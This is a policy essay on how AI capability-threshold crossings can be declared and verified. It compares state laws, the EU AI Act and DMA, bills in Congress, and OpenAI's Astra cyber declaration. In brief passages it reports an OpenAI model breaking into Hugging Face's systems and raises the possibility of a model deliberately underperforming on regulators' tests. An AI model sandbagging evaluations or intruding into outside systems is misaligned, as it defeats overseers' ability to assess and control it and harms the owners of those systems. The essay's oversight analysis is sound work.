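Suppose instead that declaring would cost the developer $600 million in delay, inspectors examine a quarter of undeclared models, and an inspection detects a real crossing 80% of the time. The chance of discovering an undeclared crossing is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. The penalty must therefore be at least $600 million / 0.2 = $3 billion for declaring to cost the developer no more, on average, than not declaring.

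This figure is rough, and including some of the omitted factors would lower it. If discovery forces the same delay that a declaration would have, the developer saves less by staying silent. The condition becomes q × d × (F + C) ≥ C, and the required penalty falls to $2.4 billion. A developer may also fear an accident. If hiding the crossing adds a 2% chance of a disaster that would cost the company $10 billion, the expected loss is $200 million, which lowers the original $3 billion penalty to $2 billion.

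The condition also assumes that the developer knows its model has crossed the threshold. But a heavy penalty for hiding a finding gives the developer a reason to avoid making one, for example by postponing the most revealing test. So the penalty has to come with a duty to test on a schedule.

### What three state laws require

California, New York and Illinois have all passed frontier AI laws, with maximum penalties far below $3 billion. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025), a large developer can incur this penalty by failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited statement, failing to report an incident or breaking its own safety framework. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois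 Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports the same figures for Illinois.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Mandatory outside audit | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protections in the law | Yes, but not for contractors | None | Yes |

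Legislators in two of the states had considered higher penalties. A California Legislature analysis lists a cut from $10 million among the changes to the bill, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes cuts from $10 million and $30 million. Even $30 million would have been 1% of the penalty in the example.

If a silent developer has a 20% chance of being discovered, a $1 million fine costs it $200,000 on average, while declaring costs $600 million. Better inspection would barely help, because even if discovery were certain, a $3 million fine would outweigh the cost of declaring only when the resulting delay costs less than $3 million. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) includes damage of more than $1 billion in its definition of catastrophic risk, a thousand times the maximum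 fine.

Simply raising the fine to $3 billion also has a problem, because some developers might be unable to pay it. In California and New York, the stricter duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the fine could be about six years' revenue for the smallest of them. A fine larger than a company can pay deters it no more than one just large enough to bankrupt it.

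A developer that stayed silent about a crossing also probably would not break these laws. They require developers to report critical safety incidents, but a model's becoming able to do harm is not an incident. California's legislators narrowed some categories of incident to those that result in harm. A model could cross the research threshold months before anyone outside the company noticed any damage.

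The closest thing to a report that a threshold has been crossed is a summary of the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. California requires these summaries and keeps them confidential. Illinois also requires them, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). The summaries matter for automated AI research because a model that speeds up research does so inside the company, perhaps long before its release. But the state learns only what the developer's assessment found. If the developer never concluded that the model had crossed the threshold, an accurate summary can omit the crossing.

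A developer might instead be liable for breaking its own framework or for making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, but both routes are narrow. If the framework lets the company decide when a threshold is crossed, delaying that decision is unlikely to break it. California also exempts false statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances, a defence that is easier to make when the threshold depends heavily on judgment.

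The attorneys general of all three states can seek penalties. New York will also have an office in its Department of Financial Services, which can make rules once the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Only Illinois requires an outside audit. Its auditors assess compliance with the law and the developer's internal controls, according to the law firm Clark Hill. An auditor could find that a company had skipped a test it promised to run, but the audit is not an independent assessment of what the model can do.

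The laws have defenders. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, defends California's approach as a way to produce evidence for later policies. It also says the state needs a stronger system for evaluating models, better information on serious incidents, and a response to AI that fully automates AI research. These are reasonable defences of a first step, but a two-key trigger built on these laws alone would have a weak second key.

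### OpenAI's declaration on Astra

OpenAI spoke about Astra in August 2026 even though, by the arithmetic above, it had almost no legal reason to do so. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model is Critical if, with no human help, it can find previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") of every severity in many hardened critical systems that are in real use, and can turn those flaws into working attacks. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when someone gives it only a broad goal. OpenAI cited internal tests and expert assessments but gave no scores. OpenAI said it had reached the conclusion "last night", but a later post dates the determination to 7 August.

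OpenAI did not say who decided. Presumably the company's leadership did, advised by the Safety Advisory Group, but the Astra system card mentions them only in connection with the later question of whether the safeguards were good enough for release.

The announcement led OpenAI to pause work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and to extend monitoring to all uses of the model with tools. On 18 August OpenAI reported that many of these workloads were still paused and that its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was on hold. It estimated that monitoring increased the computing used for monitored inference by roughly 20%.

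OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks, but that followed a separate incident in which another of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That incident also contributed to the tighter security, so the burden of the declaration alone is hard to estimate.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, once the new security requirements were in place. On 1 September, having published much more evidence, it confirmed that Astra was Critical. OpenAI reported that Astra had found and used two zero-days while working on a set of recently disclosed browser-engine flaws. In longer trials, experts supervised the model for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break into a browser, although the experts later realised that this build lacked some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to break into the official release.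 An attack on a hardened operating system took less than 12 hours.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after confirming that the model had crossed the threshold and just under four weeks after first raising the possibility. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company initially limited the strongest cyber features to a small group of testers.

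No outside body publicly confirmed that Astra was Critical. OpenAI had promised to work with government agencies and safety organisations on testing, and it did hire or invite outsiders. The most relevant results come from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found several zero-days. Irregular concluded that the model could pose "meaningful risk to real-world systems". But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and it did not say whether Astra had crossed OpenAI's threshold.

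This case would have been awkward for a real two-key trigger. OpenAI's experts saw Astra break into hardened systems, and Irregular's experts did not. The threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, which is vague enough to support either answer. A verifier that relied on Irregular's results could reasonably have refused to confirm OpenAI's declaration. Astra would then have stayed officially below Critical, even if OpenAI was right that it had crossed the threshold.

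The Michael Dukakis Institute praises OpenAI for disclosing facts against its own interest, but objects that Critical is still OpenAI's threshold, "on OpenAI's scale, assessed by OpenAI". The objection seems right, and it also applies to Astra's result on self-improvement, where outsiders had much less evidence.

### What one declaration reveals about silence

The Astra case is evidence that a developer will sometimes declare to its own disadvantage, and on a suspicion rather than a firm finding. It is more persuasive than a High finding because Critical is the top level of OpenAI's scale and the company held back work on a leading model.

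It reveals much less about how often developers stay silent, because outsiders see only the crossings that developers declare. A single declaration is equally consistent with a company that has had one crossing and reported it and a company that has had four and reported one.

How much a developer's silence should reassure anyone depends on that unknown rate. With the error rates and the 10% prior chance of a crossing from the earlier examples, silence lowers the chance to about 2.4% if the developer always reports a positive result. If it reports only half of its positive results, silence lowers the chance to about 6.6%. If it never reports them, the chance stays at 10%.

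Astra may also have been an unusually easy case for candour. OpenAI was already under scrutiny over Hugging Face, so hiding a dangerous cyber model would have been very risky. Better safeguards also gave it a way to release the model within weeks. A developer whose model had automated AI research might face a much longer halt and fear that a competitor would overtake it in the meantime. We can't infer from Astra what OpenAI, or a less forthcoming company, would do in that situation.

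### The 737 MAX

Aviation regulators have left the first round of certification to manufacturers for longer. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates much of this work. At Boeing, a unit of company employees examined designs and made findings on the FAA's behalf, while the FAA supervised the unit and could take work back.

The work the FAA delegated to Boeing on the 737 MAX eventually included safety assessments covering MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, but later extended it to low speeds and let it move the horizontal tail about four times as far, based on a single sensor's reading.

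The US transportation department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents detailing this change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those training officials about MCAS. By then, 346 people had died in two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, in which a faulty sensor reading had set off MCAS.

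The FAA had more power than the verifier in a plain two-key design, because it could examine any part of the plane without Boeing's invitation. That did not help the officials who did not know the software had changed. An AI verifier would face this problem constantly, because developers keep training their models and giving them new tools after testing them. A confirmation, or a finding that a model is below the threshold, can be out of date within weeks.

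Congress reformed the system in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including information about systems that can change a plane's flight path without a command from the crew. The FAA approves each new member of a manufacturer's certification unit, and the law bars supervisors from interfering with members' work. It also extended whistleblower protections to manufacturers' employees.

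Congress kept the delegation system. Without it, the FAA would have needed far more engineers, and an AI regulator would be in the same position. The reforms seem to have partly worked. In 2024 an expert panel created by the Act found that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against members of its unit but could still retaliate through pay and furlough rankings.

### Repairing the design

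Defenders of the two-key trigger can likewise reply that AI rules should keep the developer's declaration and add ways to find out when one is missing.

Random inspection is the most direct. If inspectors examined every model instead of a quarter of them, the penalty needed in the earlier example would fall from $3 billion to $750 million. If a developer that was caught also had to accept the delay it had tried to avoid, $150 million would be enough. Both sums are far above the state maximums, but a legislature could plausibly enact the lower one.

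An inspector may find a crossing that the developer has not declared. If the trigger still requires the developer to declare the crossing, the company pays a fine and carries on. If the inspector's finding is enough, the regulator can declare alone. The second option is better, but it means that random inspection repairs the design partly by dropping the two-key requirement.

Whistleblowers can report what an inspector would miss. Suppose an employee has a 50% chance of reporting a hidden crossing, independently of any inspection. The chance of discovery rises from 20% to 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%, and the penalty needed to make declaring worthwhile falls from $3 billion to $1 billion. California's law requires developers to update whistleblowers monthly on an investigation, and covered employees can sue over retaliation, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. But California's legislature removed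 contractors from the bill's protections, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's final law omits whistleblower protections.

This safeguard could also weaken as the threshold for automated AI research gets closer, because fewer employees may see the evidence of a crossing as AI systems do more of the work.

A duty to report near-crossings would bring the verifier in earlier. Developers have already reported some voluntarily. OpenAI warned in June 2025 that its models were approaching its High threshold for biology. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an "early warning" level for cyberattacks, and that a revision within months might reach the full threshold. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) welcomed Google's disclosure but called it "chilling" that the company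 alone had decided how to determine the threshold and whether a model had crossed it.

Near-crossing reports are easier to obtain because they cost developers less. If such a report leads only to closer attention from a verifier, which costs the developer $5 million, then with a 20% chance of discovery, the penalty needed to deter concealment is $25 million instead of $3 billion. The report also makes later silence more informative, because a verifier that knows a model was close to the threshold in March can ask in June why the developer has reported nothing since.

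The developer could also keep quiet about a near-crossing. A law can reduce that risk by tying the report to a definite trigger, such as a score within a set distance of a warning level on a named test, rather than to the company's sense of being close. It could also require an executive to sign a statement every quarter that no model has crossed the threshold, with the test results attached. Saying nothing would then break the law, and a lie would be much easier to prosecute than an omission. An executive could still sign in good faith on the basis of a mistaken assessment, so the verifier would need to test some of these statements itself.

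## Regulator declares unless the developer rebuts

Under a rebuttable trigger, the regulator can declare a crossing without waiting for the developer to admit it, or the law can presume one from an easily measured fact. If the developer does not respond, the declaration or presumption stands.

The European Union's AI Act is the clearest example in AI law. It is too new to show how well rebuttal works, but the EU has used almost the same procedure on large technology platforms since 2023. The US tried a different version on financial firms after the 2008 crisis.

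### The compute presumption in the EU AI Act

The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", who must evaluate those models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Under Article 51, a model is in this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

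Regulators would struggle to apply that definition directly, so Article 51 adds a presumption. If a developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train a model, the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. A common rule of thumb for estimating training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives roughly 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the limit. A developer can do this sum before training starts, which is the great attraction of compute as a test.

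The European Commission's *Article 52* page sets out the full procedure. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the limit, or of learning that it will. With the notice, it may argue that the model's specific characteristics mean that it "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk. If the arguments are not well enough substantiated and the developer has not demonstrated that the model presents no such risk, the Commission must reject them, and the model stays in the category.

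Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission to answer. On the most natural reading, the presumption holds until it does, so delay harms the developer rather than the public.

The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, even one below the compute limit, based on criteria that include benchmark results, autonomy and number of users. Here the Commission must first justify the designation. But after designation, the developer must wait six months to request a reassessment, and must then give objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission refuses, the developer must wait another six months to ask again.

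The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI has since amended the Act, but the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 shows no changes to Article 52.

The Act has a gap that matters for automated AI research. Its rules for general-purpose models apply when a company places a model on the EU market, and its recitals (the explanatory notes at the front) suggest that using a model for purely internal processes usually doesn't count as doing so. A company that kept its best model for its own researchers might have no obligations to the Commission until it released the model, which by then could have helped to build its successor.

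### The scientific panel's alert

A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts can flag models for the Commission by sending a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel needs only a reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions in Article 51. It must describe the facts and explain its reasons.

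The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a simple majority of all panel members, not just those who vote, for an alert. On a full panel of 60, that means 31 members. If 20 members don't vote, 31 of the other 40 (78%) have to agree. The panel's rules of procedure may make this easier, because they must cover voting by "silence procedure", in which members who raise no objection normally count as agreeing.

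The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers, which include demanding documents and evaluating the model, or close the alert. If it asks the panel for more information, the two weeks start only when the alert is complete. The Commission "may" act but does not have to, so even a unanimous panel cannot classify a model on its own. An inquiry needs both a majority vote of the panel and the AI Office's agreement, which makes the alert a two-key trigger.

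A majority seems a high bar for such a modest step. The Commission requires one because an alert may have serious implications for the developer. But the immediate effect of a false alarm is to use up about two weeks of the AI Office's time, and when false alarms do so little harm, weighing the expected losses favours letting fewer members raise one. The member leading a task already needs only a third of the panel's approval to ask the AI Office to obtain documents from a developer. A third would probably be a better bar for alerts too.

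The panel's knowledge is also limited. The AI Office can refuse a document request it considers unnecessary or disproportionate. The rules exclude anyone who works for an AI developer, or has a contract with one that could affect their independence. This is sensible, but it rules out most of those who know best whether models can automate AI research.

As of early December 2026, no designation on the Commission's own initiative, rebuttal or qualified alert appears to have become public. The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models only that August, so the absence of public cases may be weak evidence of how the procedure will work.

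### Rebuttals under the Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) does have a record. It puts duties on "gatekeepers", companies whose platforms are important gateways between businesses and their customers. The law presumes that a company is a gatekeeper for a service if it meets these tests:

- It has had EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, and it offers the service in at least three member states.
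- The service has at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, and has had them in each of the last three financial years.

The company must notify the Commission within two months of meeting the tests. The Commission then has 45 working days from receiving complete information to designate it a gatekeeper. As under the AI Act, the company can submit "sufficiently substantiated" arguments that its service is an exception. The Commission can reject arguments that don't manifestly call the presumption into question. If they do, it can open a market investigation, which it aims to finish within five months. A gatekeeper has six months after designation to comply.

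| Date of decision | Rebuttals accepted | Rebuttals rejected |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Gmail, Outlook.com, Samsung Internet Browser | TikTok |
| February 2024, after investigations | iMessage, Bing, Edge, Microsoft Advertising | None |
| May 2024 | TikTok Ads, X Ads | None |
| October 2024, after an investigation | X | None |
| February 2026 | Apple Ads, Apple Maps | None |

That makes twelve rebuttals accepted and one rejected. The count excludes disputes about the boundaries between services, such as Apple's unsuccessful argument that Safari was three browsers.

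Companies mostly contested the designations they had a good chance of avoiding, so the twelve-to-one result against the Commission overstates how often the presumption was wrong. Google, for example, did not try to rebut the presumption for its search engine. By the end of 2024, 33 services had met the numerical tests, and the Commission had decided not to designate 10 of them. By the Commission's own later judgment, the presumption was wrong about 30% of the time. That error rate is fairly high, but the rebuttals corrected the errors, as intended.

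The tests gave the wrong result for Bing and iMessage because they use fixed numbers, while the importance of a gateway depends partly on what else people use. Bing had enough European users to meet the test but was tiny next to Google, and iMessage was in a similar position next to WhatsApp. The AI Act has the same mismatch, because its compute limit is fixed but its definition of high-impact capabilities refers to the most advanced models, which keep improving. A developer that trained a model just above 10^25 operations in late 2026 could reasonably argue that the model is nowhere near the frontier.

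In the rejected case, ByteDance argued that TikTok was a challenger to established platforms, that most of ByteDance's market value came from China, and that TikTok's users also used other social networks. The EU's General Court upheld the Commission's decision in July 2024. It found that TikTok had grown very fast, to about half the size of Facebook or Instagram, and that ByteDance's value showed it could make money from TikTok's users. TikTok may well have been a challenger in 2018, but by 2023 that description no longer fit.

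The presumption also saved time. The DMA's rules began to apply in May 2023, and the Commission designated 22 services that September. When it announced those designations, it also announced an investigation into Apple's iPadOS. iPadOS did not meet the numerical tests, so the Commission itself had to show that it was an important gateway, which took almost eight months.

This record is less encouraging for AI because nobody outside a developer can easily say whether its internal model has doubled the pace of its research. In the DMA cases, the evidence was mostly about users, revenue and rivals, and the Commission could ask other companies whether Apple or Microsoft had described the market fairly.

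The other problem is that Apple had no gatekeeper duties for iMessage during the five months the Commission spent considering its rebuttal. The delay did little harm in messaging, but if a model had doubled the pace of AI progress, five months would bring as much progress as ten months did before. An AI law that copied the DMA should therefore keep at least the basic precautions in force while the regulator considers a rebuttal.

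### The Financial Stability Oversight Council

The US Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council in 2010. The Council can designate a non-bank financial firm whose distress could threaten the country's financial stability, and the Federal Reserve then supervises that firm. At least two-thirds of the Council's ten voting members must vote for designation, and the Treasury Secretary must be one of them. The firm can contest a proposed designation at a hearing and a final one in court.

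The Council also used numerical thresholds, starting with $50 billion in assets, but only to decide which firms to study. A firm that exceeded them was not presumed to warrant designation, and the Council had to make the whole case itself. It designated four firms, and all four designations had ended by October 2018.

| Firm | Designated | Designation ended | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017 | Council rescinded it |
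| GE Capital | July 2013 | June 2016 | Council rescinded it |
| Prudential Financial | September 2013 | October 2018 | Council rescinded it |
| MetLife | December 2014 | March 2016 | Court struck it down |

At least one of the four cases had the result the rule was meant to produce. GE Capital became less dangerous by selling more than half of its assets and relying less on short-term borrowing. This shows why a developer should be able to get out of a designation by changing what it does.

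MetLife is the worrying case. A federal judge ruled that the Council had departed from its own guidance by not assessing how likely MetLife was to fall into financial distress, and that it should have considered what designation would cost the company. The Council appealed, then dropped the appeal in January 2018 under a new administration. In 2019 it adopted guidance that made designation harder, partly by requiring a cost-benefit analysis, and in 2023 it reversed much of that guidance.

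The Council took three years to designate its first firms, while the Commission designated its first gatekeepers four months after the DMA's rules began to apply. The presumption is only part of the reason, because counting users is also easier than predicting how a firm's collapse would spread. But AI regulators have a forecasting problem much closer to the Council's. If a court let a regulator act only after showing how likely a model was to cause harm, the developer would hold most of the evidence the regulator needed.

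### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before the US Congress in late 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ on who tests the models and who has to persuade whom.

The SAFE AI Act is the most demanding proposal. Its three sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

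The other two bills rely on independent verification organisations for testing. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as a full licensing regime, which would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.

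Under the original FRONTIER Act, from July, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after making a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Representative Trahan, explains that the developer could then seek an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary would have the burden of justifying the order. Courts could review the order afterwards. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary would need a fresh finding to renew it.

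| | SAFE AI Act draft | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the company | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary can block release | The government must approve release | The government can block a dangerous model |
| How the developer can answer | Sponsors promise "due process" | By making its case for approval | July version: a hearing where the government has the burden of proof |
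| If the government does nothing | Release probably goes ahead after testing | No release | Release goes ahead |

FRONTIER's hearing is nearly the opposite of a rebuttable trigger. The developer has to stop when the Secretary issues the order, but it doesn't have to prove that its model is safe. This is reasonable in an emergency, because a regulator that can shut down a company's research should have to explain why. But it is a poor way to certify a threshold, because a model would be able to automate research long before it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

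The July bill's penalties could exceed the $600 million in delay that declaring a crossing cost the developer in the earlier example. A developer that violated an order could owe up to $10 million per violation per day, or $900 million over a 90-day order. But the penalties are for violating an order, not for failing to declare a crossing, so they have no effect until the Secretary has found the problem.

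Under MONITOR, a regulator that never answers blocks a model's release because the developer needs its approval, just as a missing vote blocks release when every body has to clear a model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework with the opposite default. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have to evaluate each model before release, but it could not block deployment, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline. The Institute objects that this requirement would constrain developers only as far as CAISI had the capacity to carry out evaluations. A staff shortage would therefore let models through unevaluated under that framework but delay their release under MONITOR.

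Requiring approval before release is less useful for automated AI research, because a developer could use its best model for that work internally, never release it, and so never apply for approval. SAFE handles this better because its evaluators would test models before internal use. It would also let CAISI require companies to set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to maintain meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

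That power would partly avoid the need to declare that a model has crossed a research threshold. A regulator would instead have to show that capabilities had grown faster than the limit. This is still hard to measure, but it doesn't require judging whether a model could replace a company's whole research staff.

The main problem with SAFE is that most of its measures, apart from the emergency powers that would start almost immediately, would take 18 months. If AI progressed twice as fast during that time, it would advance by three years' worth at the current pace before the evaluators had their full powers.

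### Who should have to produce the evidence

The basic argument for a rebuttable trigger is that the developer sees the evidence first and can produce it most easily. If evidence is missing, the developer can usually supply it in days, while a regulator would first have to negotiate access.

If the regulator presumes that a model has crossed a threshold, developers whose models are clearly below it will hurry to prove that, and the ones that stay silent will mostly be those that can't. The regulator is acting like the buyers in a 1981 analysis by the economist Paul Milgrom. In that analysis, a seller can prove how good a product is but cannot fake the proof, and buyers assume the worst about anything the seller leaves out. A seller with an excellent product therefore reveals its quality. A seller with a slightly worse one then does the same, so that buyers don't mistake the product for something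 worse still, and this continues until only the worst sellers have nothing to gain by speaking.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it was when Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 and when OpenAI first raised the alarm about Astra. Under a rebuttable trigger with a strict standard of proof, both models would probably have been treated as crossing the threshold immediately. That would have been right for Astra, judging by OpenAI's finding three weeks later, but may have been a false alarm for Opus 4.6.

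The cost of each mistake suggests how strict the standard should be. Let p be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, given all the evidence, and let R again be how many times worse a missed crossing is than a false alarm. Treating the threshold as crossed has the lower expected loss whenever

p > 1 / (1 + R).

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should have to bring the probability that the threshold has been crossed below about 9%. If a miss is 50 times as bad, the probability should have to be below about 2%. The ordinary "more likely than not" standard in civil courts would be right only if the two mistakes were equally bad.

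These standards are demanding, but a developer can meet them. With the error rates and the 10% prior from the earlier examples, one negative result lowers the probability of a crossing to 2.4%. That is enough for a rebuttal if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, but just short of enough if it is 50 times as bad. A second negative result, with independent errors, lowers the probability to about 0.5%, which meets both standards.

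But a developer might run five such tests and submit only the best result. If its model has crossed the threshold, each test has a 20% chance of missing it, so the chance that at least one comes out negative is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. A model that has not crossed will almost always produce at least one negative result too. A regulator that knew about this selection would lower its estimate of the probability of a crossing only from 10% to about 7%, while one that didn't know would lower it to 2.4% and let through many models it should have stopped.

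Milgrom's argument fails at the same point. His buyers know that the seller has proof of the product's quality, so they can infer that the quality is poor if the seller withholds it. A regulator often won't know which tests a developer has run, so the developer can hide a bad result by never mentioning the test. The best remedy is to agree on the tests before anyone runs them and to require all the results. The regulator should also run some tests itself, although this wouldn't help if the model deliberately underperformed on everyone's tests.

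Another objection is that the regulator may never have grounds to declare a crossing. Someone there must first suspect a particular model, and political pressure may discourage them from looking. *Congress moves at tech pace* finds this weakness in the July FRONTIER Act. The bill would make developers report incidents, but would give the government no power to issue subpoenas or demand documents. The only mandatory route to an emergency order would be a duty on verification organisations to refer dangers within 72 hours, which would cover only about five companies.

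A legal presumption solves this problem because it applies even when no one is suspicious. But the presumption is only as reliable as the fact behind it, and compute is a poor guide to what a model can do. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example of ordinary progress, a capability that needed 10^25 operations in 2024 needs only about 10^24 two years later. A fixed limit would therefore miss a growing number of capable models. The AI Act at least lets the Commission amend its limit. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets a limit of 10^26 operations and allows the regulator only to raise it, even though better algorithms are a reason to lower it.

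A compute limit also produces false alarms, especially for a threshold as specific as automated research. Suppose 20 models are above the limit and only one can automate research. The other 19 developers all have to prove that theirs cannot. If 80% of them succeed, the regulator has read 20 rebuttals and still has about four false alarms for one real crossing.

Compute is a bad way to decide who has to halt their research, but it is still a good way to decide which developers have to notify the regulator and submit to testing. Developers can't easily miscount it by a factor of ten, and these duties are fairly light.

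A presumption for automated research would need a fact closer to the capability. One candidate is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. A law could presume a crossing once the time horizon reaches two months, the level at which the essay on OpenAI's red line proposed a halt, and let the developer rebut this by showing that its model succeeds on METR's tasks but fails at real research. That would probably produce far fewer false alarms than a compute limit. But someone would have to test internal models regularly, and a developer that expected a bad result would have a reason to delay the test.

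The law could presume that a threshold has been crossed whenever a developer misses a scheduled test. The regulator could then start the process without inside knowledge, because it would only need to know that the deadline had passed without a test. The developer could rebut the presumption by running the test.

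## Any one of several bodies declares alone

An any-party trigger lets any one of several bodies start the process without the others' consent. For an AI threshold, these bodies might include the developer, a national regulator, a government testing institute and an independent evaluator such as METR. By contrast, a rebuttable trigger relies on one regulator, or on a fact that someone has to measure, to start the process.

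### What the rule has to specify

The rule must list the bodies exactly, because others can ignore a declaration from a body whose place on the list is in doubt. It must also set a standard of evidence high enough that a body can't declare whatever it believes, but short of proof, because the developer would hold most of the proof. Requiring written reasons and the supporting test results seems a sensible minimum.

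The rules may allow the other bodies to cancel a declaration afterwards. If there are n bodies and cancellation takes m votes, a declaration survives once everyone has voted only if at least n − m + 1 bodies support it. With five bodies and cancellation by any three, a declaration needs three supporters to survive, the same as in an ordinary majority vote. If cancellation takes four votes, two supporters are enough. Unlike in a majority vote, the response starts immediately, and a body that never answers counts as supporting the declaration.

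A right to raise a concern is much weaker than a right to declare. Someone else must listen, and perhaps reply, but the threshold counts as uncrossed until that party acts. The EU scientific panel, for example, can issue alerts, but the AI Office decides what happens next.

### The case for letting one body act

A regulator may fail to declare a crossing for reasons unrelated to the evidence, such as a staff shortage, close ties to the company or fear of a lawsuit. Suppose each body has a 30% chance of being unwilling to declare, whatever it finds, and that these failures are independent. A single regulator then fails to declare a real crossing 30% of the time. Under a two-key trigger, this rises to 51%, because either body can block the declaration by refusing. If any one of three bodies can declare alone, a real crossing goes undeclared only when all three are unwilling, which happens about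 3% of the time.

An any-party trigger would also have simplified the Astra case, in which Irregular's results did not clearly support OpenAI's declaration. The declaration would have stood without anyone having to settle the disagreement first.

This protection works only if the bodies can see the evidence. If three bodies are allowed to declare but only the developer can test its internal models, then in practice only the developer can declare. This is a serious limit for automated AI research, which happens inside the company. The rule also protects against only one kind of capture. It stops a captured body from suppressing a warning, but a body that wants to hurt a company can still raise a false one because no other body has to agree.

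### The unilateralist's curse

Even well-meaning bodies will probably declare too often, because the most alarmed of them decides. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, believing they could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same and hadn't, but one person who underestimated the harm was enough.

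The curse resembles the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who has overestimated what the item is worth. In the model, N bodies each want to act only if the true value of acting, V, is above zero. None of them knows V. Each sees V plus a random error, and the errors are independent, with cumulative distribution F. If V is negative, the chance that a given body wrongly thinks the action worthwhile is

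p = 1 − F(−V),

and the chance that at least one of the N bodies does so is

P = 1 − F(−V)^N.

Here the action is declaring a crossing. Its value, V, is positive if the crossing is real and the response is worth having, and negative if the declaration would be a false alarm. Suppose V is −1 and the bodies' errors in estimating it are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. One body acting alone would raise the false alarm 16% of the time. The chance that at least one body raises it is 29% with two bodies, about 50% with four and 82% with ten. This happens even though no body is selfish and each is as likely to underestimate V as to overestimate it.

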